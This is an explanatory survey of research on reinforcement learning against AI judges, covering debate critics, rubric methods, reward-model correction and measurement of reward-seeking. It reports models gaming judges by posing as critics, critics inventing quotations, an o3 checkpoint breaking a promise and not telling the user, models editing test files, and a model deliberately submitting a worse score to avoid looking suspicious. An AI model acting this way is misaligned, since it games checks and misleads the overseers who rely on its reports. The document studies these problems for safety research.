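In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue before a judge and each is rewarded for winning. Much of the early work measured whether the arguments helped the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training the debaters made the judge's verdicts more accurate, which earlier attempts had failed to show. But developers mainly want to know whether debate improves the answers of the model being trained.

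Brown-Cohen and Kenton tested this on competition mathematics. The policy was a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of new problems. The policy started with slightly lower accuracy than the judge and soon passed it. They used the known answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

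In the debate runs, one model wrote a solution and then, under a different prompt, wrote a critique of it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favored the solution, the solution received a reward of 0.75 and the critique 0.25. A developer would keep only the solution when deploying the model, so the critic exists only to improve the training reward.

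Without a critic, the judge's reward kept rising while true accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The policy learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes claimed that the problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A judge's evaluations can therefore become less thorough even when its weights are frozen, because the text it reads has changed.

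These tricks transferred easily to new problems. When the team based the reward on true answers, the policy scored much higher on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was far smaller when the reward came from the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to particular questions.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to it. Training on true answers peaked at 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on true answers. The agreement between the judge's verdicts and the truth also lasted much longer. The two-point gain is modest, but the stability matters more because a developer without known answers can't identify the best checkpoint.

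The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. A given number of steps therefore probably changed those solutions much less, so the debate runs may seem more stable partly because they trained more slowly. But slower training alone should produce the same peak later, and the debate runs peaked higher. When the team matched earlier and later versions of the two players against each other, neither player improved consistently after about 40% of training. A lower learning rate can raise the peak by itself, though, so a baseline trained at the same low rate would be a fairer comparison.

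### How a dishonest critic can still help

The critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because confirming a solution earned no reward. It pointed out skipped steps, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. These quibbles occasionally won a vote but seldom a majority.

The invented judge from the first section, which scores correct answers 0.9 and fooling answers 1.0, shows why this may be good enough. Suppose a critic's attacks lower the scores of correct answers by 0.05 and those of fooling answers by 0.2, because a real mistake is easier to attack. The scores become 0.85 and 0.80, and training now makes fooling answers rarer. If the attacks lower both scores by 0.3, the gap is still 0.1 and fooling answers take over as fast as before, even though the judge looks much stricter. A critic that exaggerates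 or even lies can still help, as long as its attacks lower the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones.

A test with a weakened judge fits this account. The team turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the policy hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and letting the policy rebut the critic slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the policy became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critic. In these debates, however, the critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the policy had misread the question, while the policy replied in bold and capital letters. Adding a rebuttal did not help with the normal judge.

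When the team told the policy to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but rose during training to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than following the instruction. This is a mild test, since a prompt is much easier to override than a goal the model has already learned.

### Critics that hack the judge

Debate worked only after the team limited the length of the critic's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the policy's accuracy then collapsed. If every solution loses, right and wrong ones earn nearly the same reward, so the policy can learn little from it.

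Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, all prevented this. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although the policy's accuracy stayed stable. Even the restrained critics demanded that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Brown-Cohen and Kenton think that debate training by default leads players to hack the judge unless something restricts them.

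A 150-word limit may not leave a critic enough room to explain a subtle error in a long solution. The judge's response to good arguments also limited the critic's progress. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the team trained it with known answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or it may have changed its verdicts too rarely.

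All of these experiments used mathematics problems with a single final answer. Judges may be much worse at telling a sound objection from a merely persuasive one on questions of taste or public policy. The judge and the model being trained were also similar, so the results may not hold for a judge that is much weaker than that model or very different from it.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton contrast their result with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which the critic learned to exploit a weaker judge with spurious objections. The policy's accuracy rose even as this exploitation got worse. Both could happen if the objections hurt right and wrong solutions about equally, since the verdicts would become less reliable without favoring wrong answers. The starting model in that experiment had already nearly mastered the problems, which Brown-Cohen and Kenton think is why its developers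 limited its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's own policy had more room to improve at both solving and criticizing.

### When a critique improves the verdict

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions under which a critic helps. They did not train any models. A stronger model answered programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ask for the rule behind a set of colored grids, and a weaker model judged the answers. In one setup, the stronger model defended its answer unopposed. In the other, a second copy of the stronger model could agree or object.

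The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Answering model and critic | Judge | Change with critic | Checking without critic | Checking with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
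| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few for Elasky and colleagues to tell whether the critic's accuracy, the judge's checking, or general capability explains the difference. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

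Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers. In the successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. Under the theory of random errors, that would raise J by 0.07 to 0.10. The effect in training could be larger if the newly rejected answers included tricks that would otherwise have spread.

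Rebuttals changed almost nothing here, unlike in the training runs with a weakened judge. But these critics had never been trained to beat the judge. When the critic is honest, a judge that summarizes objections without checking them does almost as well as one that checks them, but it would be easy to mislead for a critic rewarded for persuading it.

### Whether the critic itself needs training

The research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n selection to test whether an opposing critic prevents the decline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 programming, proof and puzzle questions, and 50 critiques of each solution. A Qwen model scored the results as the judge. On programming questions, picking solutions by the judge's score alone lowered true accuracy, and adding an ordinary critique removed this decline. Picking the most damaging critiques made no measurable further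 difference, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

By contrast, Brown-Cohen and Kenton found in preliminary runs that debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the policy.

The amount of optimization may explain the disagreement. Picking the best of 20 solutions corresponds to at most about 2 nats of KL divergence, and nothing learned on one question carries over to the next. In reinforcement learning, a policy can learn over thousands of attempts what a particular critic misses, then exploit those gaps on every problem. A frozen critic might therefore help under light optimization but become another fixed target for the policy to exploit under heavy optimization. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that a trained critic may help only once the policy has begun to exploit an untrained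 one.

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that has little to gain from persuasion. The critic names one specific error it expects to find in an answer, such as a wrong date or an input that crashes a program. An external tool then checks the claim. The critic earns the reward if the tool confirms the error, and the policy earns it otherwise.

This training raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training gave 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. Training on a conventional reward model's scores gave 72.3%, and it made the policy slightly less accurate on four-sentence biographies. However, the same fact-checking system settled the disputes in training and measured the final result, so the policy may also have learned to exploit that system's errors.

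Wu and colleagues also improved results on programming, where running the code can settle a dispute. The method suits long answers made up of claims that can be checked separately. It is less useful when the objection is that an essay is dull or that an experimental plan rests on a doubtful assumption, because no tool can be used to check whether the objection is right.

### Rubrics that change at random

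A developer can also vary the judge's criteria during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. The training judge, GPT-4o mini, graded all 16 answers to a prompt with the same shortened rubric, so their scores remained comparable. The gold measure was Claude Sonnet 4.6's grades using the full rubrics of two separate benchmarks.

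The results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy are in the table. All figures are gold scores in percentage points.

| Criteria dropped | Peak, science | Fall from peak by step 600, science | Peak, medicine | Average over steps 400–600, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 21.5 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 18.0 | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 16.4 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. The policies still lost more than 16 points in science, and dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results in medicine than dropping none. Dropping half still had an advantage when the team extended training to two full passes through the data. Each setting had only one run, and no human graded the answers.

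The mathematics suggests why the effect is limited. Let w be a criterion's weight and δ the amount by which an answer's mark on that criterion exceeds the average for its group. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, the answer's total advantage has

average = (1 − f) × sum of wδ

variance = f(1 − f) × sum of w²δ².

Suppose one answer gains four points on a single criterion and another gains one point on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both have an average advantage of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Dropout makes the reward for a single-criterion trick noisier, so the policy may learn it more slowly. But the trick's average reward is still as high as that of the broader improvement, so training can still reinforce it. Yang and colleagues offer this argument only as intuition.

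Repeated criteria weaken the method further. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. When the team grouped similar criteria and kept or dropped each group as a unit, gold scores improved further in both subjects and at every model size.

### Rubrics that respond to hacking

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) revises rubrics in response to what the policy writes. At each step, the method compares the policy's highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote with the rubric in view. A Qwen2.5-72B judge then checks whether the policy exploited a loophole to meet any criterion. If so, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition, and any answer that violates the prohibition scores zero. If not, the judge turns the most important difference in quality between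 the two answers into a new or sharper criterion.

In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the rubric required only that the answer be a script. The policy wrote Python code. After comparing the code with the reference answer, the judge added a requirement that the script be a sports announcement, not a program.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 300 steps and had Gemini 3 Pro compare its answers with GPT-4.1's. With fixed rubrics, the win rate peaked near step 100 and then declined. Adding two general rules against hacking postponed the decline to about step 220. With CARE, the win rate was still rising late in training and reached 47%.

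Both kinds of revision contributed. With only the sharper criteria, the win rate rose quickly at first but declined after about step 200. With only the repairs, it stayed fairly steady at a lower level.

Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about hacking when the reference answer was used, and with 67.1% when it was not. Policies trained without the reference answer did worse on all three benchmarks than those trained with it, and on two they did worse than policies trained with fixed rubrics. A changing judge can therefore be worse than a fixed one if the changes are based on mistaken decisions about hacking.

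CARE's success depends partly on a stronger model having already written a good answer to every training prompt, and a developer at the frontier may not have a stronger model. The evaluation wasn't fully independent either, because Gemini 3 Pro had also helped select the reference answers. The run was also short, with about 9,000 prompts and 96 per step, so the policy trained on each prompt only about three times and had few chances to find loopholes in a revised rubric.

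### Retraining a reward model on its mistakes

A judge that is a learned reward model has no rubric to rewrite, so developers have to find examples that it scores wrongly. REFORM, a method from *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses the judge's own scores to find them. A model trained to write good answers builds a response word by word, choosing from the likely words those that lower the judge's score. A second model, trained on reversed preferences, chooses words that raise the score and so produces bad answers with high scores. REFORM does this for the 5% of training pairs that it treats as most influential, then trains a new judge with the mistakes corrected.

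The new judge was slightly less accurate on ordinary pairs (62.7% versus 63.3% on one dataset and 67.0% versus 68.8% on another). On average, it was less easily misled by padding, repetition and misspellings, but slightly more easily by capital letters. In PPO training on one of the datasets, the policy trained with the new judge gave answers that Gemini rated as less harmful.

REFORM corrects the judge once, before policy training starts, and then keeps it fixed. The PPO runs also stopped early. The experiment shows that a judge can be used to help find its own mistakes, but it doesn't test whether repeated correction would fix new mistakes as fast as the policy learns to exploit them.

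Repeated correction also has risks. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle into "a newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking". They also cite work in which a model's self-generated rewards failed to produce a reliable evaluator without human preference data. CARE got outside information from GPT-4.1's reference answers, and RLAC got it from a fact-checker or from running code.

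### One judge with different outcomes

The debate experiments are the best evidence about what causes a plateau, because the judge's weights never changed. With Flash Lite as the judge throughout, accuracy peaked and then fell when there was no critic, held steady with a restrained critic, and collapsed with an unrestrained one. The plateau therefore depends on the whole training setup, and no test of the judge alone could have predicted it. The judge still matters, since weakening it made its verdicts less reliable in every version of the game.

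Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, needs added protection from strong optimization. But they tested only judges weaker than the policy. In the rubric experiments, the decline stayed small with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, even without a critic.

If the plateau depends on the training setup, a developer has to test for it again after changing any part of that setup, including the critic's word limit, the learning rate or the policy's starting ability. A critic that wins almost every debate is an obvious warning sign, even on tasks without known answers. But if the policy and the critic get better at manipulating the judge at the same pace, each could keep winning about as often as before, so the win rate would look healthy.

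## Whether training against a judge teaches the model to seek its approval

A stable gold reward shows that the policy's answers have stayed good, but not why the policy gives them. One policy might pursue the task itself, while another might predict what the judge will reward and produce that. Both give the same answers as long as the judge rewards good work, and they differ only when the judge is wrong, changes, or is absent.

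A *reward-seeking* model acts on what it believes its grader rewards, whether the grader is a judge in training, a scorer in a test, or a monitor after release. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking and gives examples of each without the other. A well-known game-playing agent hacked its reward by spinning its boat in circles to earn points, but it had no concept of a grader. A programming model might notice that it could rig its tests, but solve the problem properly because it concludes that a grader would probably catch the cheating. This model is seeking reward, but its output is what the developer wanted, so inspecting the output can't reveal the motive.

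### How judge errors can favor reward-seeking

Suppose a judge is right on 95 tasks out of 100 and makes predictable mistakes on the other five. On the 95, a policy that tries to do the task well and one that tries to get a high grade earn the same reward. On the other five, the grade-seeking policy earns more by giving the answer the judge wrongly prefers, so training favors it on those tasks. If the five mistakes were random, predicting the judge would bring no advantage. The exploitable errors that can cause a collapse therefore also reward a model for predicting its judge.

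This matters if rewarding a behavior also strengthens the motivation behind it and weakens other motivations the model might have acted on, as Puria (2026) suggests in *Puria's Shortform*.

Even an accurate grader might encourage reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research argue that working out what the grader rewards is a general strategy that scores well in many training environments. For example, a model that guesses what the tests check can pass them even when the instructions are vague.

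Developers usually correct a wrong goal by training on cases where it leads to different behavior from the right one. This may not work for a model that seeks the judge's approval, because if it predicts the judge correctly, it will give whatever answer the developer decides to reward in those cases. Training might then only teach the model what judges reward in one more situation.

### Measuring the grader gap

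A prompt that sets the grader's wishes against the user's is a poor test because capable models recognize it as one. When Højmark and colleagues tried this, one model wrote that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and submitted the code the user preferred.

The team therefore changed what the model believed by finetuning it on *synthetic documents*, which are invented articles, memos and training manuals written as though some claim were true. They made two copies of the same model. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the team calculated

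grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't − rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't.

If the copies used comprehensions 70% and 40% of the time, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both the grader and its users would have a gap of zero.

The experiment depends on a conflict between two parties' preferences. In preliminary experiments, the documents described only one party's preference, and models shifted about equally whichever party it was. Their reasoning showed that this was because they inferred that the party they cared about probably wanted the same thing. A helpful model and a reward-seeking one could therefore behave alike if the documents described only the grader's preference.

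The documents described what each party rewards but never how AI models behave, because a model might imitate any behavior they described. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents that only discussed a model's tendency to hack could raise or lower how much it hacked.

### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, with no safety training. They used three questions of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Covering all six pairs of parties on each question, in both directions, required 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint.

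Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three other parties. The gaps between those other parties stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The grader's advantage clearly grew on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise, but the results were mixed on two of the other main test sets.

A later checkpoint might simply recall the documents better, which would magnify an existing preference for the grader but leave near-zero gaps unchanged. The flat control pairs therefore don't rule out this explanation. Højmark and colleagues examined it and several others separately and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

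They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but couldn't complete its programming task without it. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards completing the task no matter what and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. For the other, they said the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 trials per condition. The last column, calculated from the rounded rates, shows how many times higher the odds of breaking the promise were when the grader rewarded completion.

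| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so reading that the company's leadership demanded honesty hardly changed its behavior when the documents also said that the grader rewarded finishing the task. But when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one did. Training had made the model's honesty depend on what it read about the grader, without making it less honest in every case.

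The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. In one example of explicit written reasoning that the team picked out, the late checkpoint cited leadership's rule and wrote that the tests would fail if it obeyed. It then broke its promise without telling the user.

### Testing the method on known cases

Nobody knows the right answer for o3 in advance, so the team also tested the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four test sets. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the original model's preference for the grader and the weaker training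 of that version.

A more independent test used two models trained by Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Redwood had rewarded them for passing programming tests, and they had learned to pass by editing the test files. On short Python problems, the average grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. Redwood had separately observed that gpt-oss-120b learned to hack faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about reward more explicitly.

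The documents never mentioned editing test files, and comprehensions have nothing to do with cheating. This suggests that the models had learned both a particular trick and a broader tendency to satisfy graders.

The original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released to the public, showed a 33-point gap, so whatever training it received before release had not removed its preference for the grader. The original Kimi model's 2-point gap isn't directly comparable, because the documents were about OpenAI's graders, users and leadership.

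### Awareness of graders in recent models

Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from several of Anthropic's *system cards*, the reports that developers publish about new models. Early in training, snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their output to match. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity also detected signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

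For Claude Fable 5, the card reports that the model's internal activity distinguished environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones, and that this distinction grew stronger during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model earned less reward and its behavior changed, mostly in style and presentation. Anthropic saw no severe misbehavior as a result.

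The card for Claude Mythos describes a more calculated case, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, whose score would not have looked unusual, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

A model can be aware of its grader without seeking its approval, so *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, treats Anthropic's findings as consistent with reward-seeking but not as direct measurements of it. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to whether it is reward-seeking. On tasks designed to elicit reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

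### From hacking to wider misbehavior

A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks might go on to misbehave elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that discovered hacks in the company's own coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated settings, according to Golechha, Black and Bloom's summary in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested the idea outside a company's production training and, as their title indicates, found some of the same effect.

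Højmark and colleagues interpret the Anthropic result as reward-seeking, in which the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. If so, the goal the model learns from cheating matters more than the programs the cheating spoils.

One remedy is *inoculation prompting*. As Anthropic describes it, the training prompts explicitly request the unwanted behavior, and the developer removes the request afterwards. A model that cheats when told to is following instructions, so the reward doesn't reinforce defiance of the developer. The method reduced the learning of unwanted behavior without much loss of useful abilities. MacDiarmid and colleagues also used it. According to Højmark and colleagues, it partly weakens the link between hacking and wider misbehavior, though they cite later work in which models still generalized badly after it.

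Penalizing cheating directly can backfire. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) explains that when a monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward, the model may learn to hack in ways the monitor can't detect. A monitor used this way has the same problem as any other imperfect judge.

The GRAFT method keeps the monitor out of the reward. The model still learns from answers the monitor flags, but those updates change only a separate set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. In experiments, deleting these weights could also prevent hacks that the monitor had missed. One plausible explanation is that once the separate weights produce the hack, learning it in the rest of the model adds less reward.

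The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), covers models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters. In a larger test, Qwen3-32B learned from a frontier model's transcripts that contained hacking, but did not learn to hack. The monitors were simple, though, and less hacking doesn't necessarily mean less reward-seeking. Measuring the grader gap before and after deleting the extra weights would help show whether GRAFT changes the model's aim or only its behavior.

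### Reasons to expect a milder problem

None of this evidence comes from ordinary RLAIF. The synthetic documents in the o3 study described an automated code grader used with checkable rewards, and Redwood's models learned to hack by passing unit tests. Reinforcement learning in general may therefore produce reward-seeking, and AI judges may encourage it no more than other graders do. They could encourage it more, because a judge's preferences give the model more to predict than a test result does, or less, if their verdicts are too inconsistent to predict.

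Researchers could test this by training three copies of one model on mathematics problems with known answers, one graded by an exact checker, one by a checker with random errors, and one by an AI judge. If exploitable errors encourage reward-seeking, the grader gap should rise fastest in the copy trained against the judge. If it rises equally in all three, replacing the judge with a program would do less to prevent reward-seeking than developers might hope.

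The o3 result also comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular setting, so a model that tracks graders when programming may not do so in conversation.

Some apparent cheating may come from unclear instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its ability to play chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that called for the model's own thinking, it used the engine in none of five attempts. The change is too large to be luck, but five attempts are too few to show that the behavior is gone, since a model that used the engine 45% of the time would have a 5% chance of avoiding it five times in a row. The result fits a model that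 had misunderstood the task, although a reward-seeking model might also take the definition as a clue about the grading.

Later training may also help. Released models usually receive safety training that the o3 checkpoints lacked. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic hypothesizes that its models' behavior improved because of new reinforcement learning and alignment environments, though it adds that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (December 2026) described a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

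A drop in cheating benefits users, but it would also occur if a reward-seeking model had learned that graders now catch cheats. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that exploitative strategies transferred to other tasks only in limited ways, but in several cases persisted more when models learned them through reinforcement learning than by imitating another model.

### When a plateau can end without more training

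People who plot gold reward against optimization usually assume that quality changes because the policy keeps training against the judge. The promise experiment shows that quality can also fall without further training against the judge. The two late copies came from the same checkpoint and were then finetuned without any reward. Documents about the grader's preferences were enough to make one copy usually keep its promise and the other usually break it. A developer who tested only the honest copy might have concluded that training had done no harm.

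A plateau in gold reward is therefore good evidence of graceful degradation only under conditions like those in which it was measured. If the next round of training uses a worse judge, a policy that pursues the task should degrade little until the judge's errors have had time to reshape it, but a policy that pursues the grade could behave worse as soon as it learns what the new judge rewards. The second kind of policy could also behave worse as soon as it infers that nobody is checking its work.

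Developers could measure the grader gap at several checkpoints along the plateau. If the gap rises while gold reward stays level, the quality of the answers increasingly depends on the grader being present and correct. A gap that stays near zero would be reassuring but harder to interpret, because a poor setup can also produce one. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked. Developers could test their setup by running the same procedure on a copy of the model deliberately trained to please the grader, where the gap should be large.
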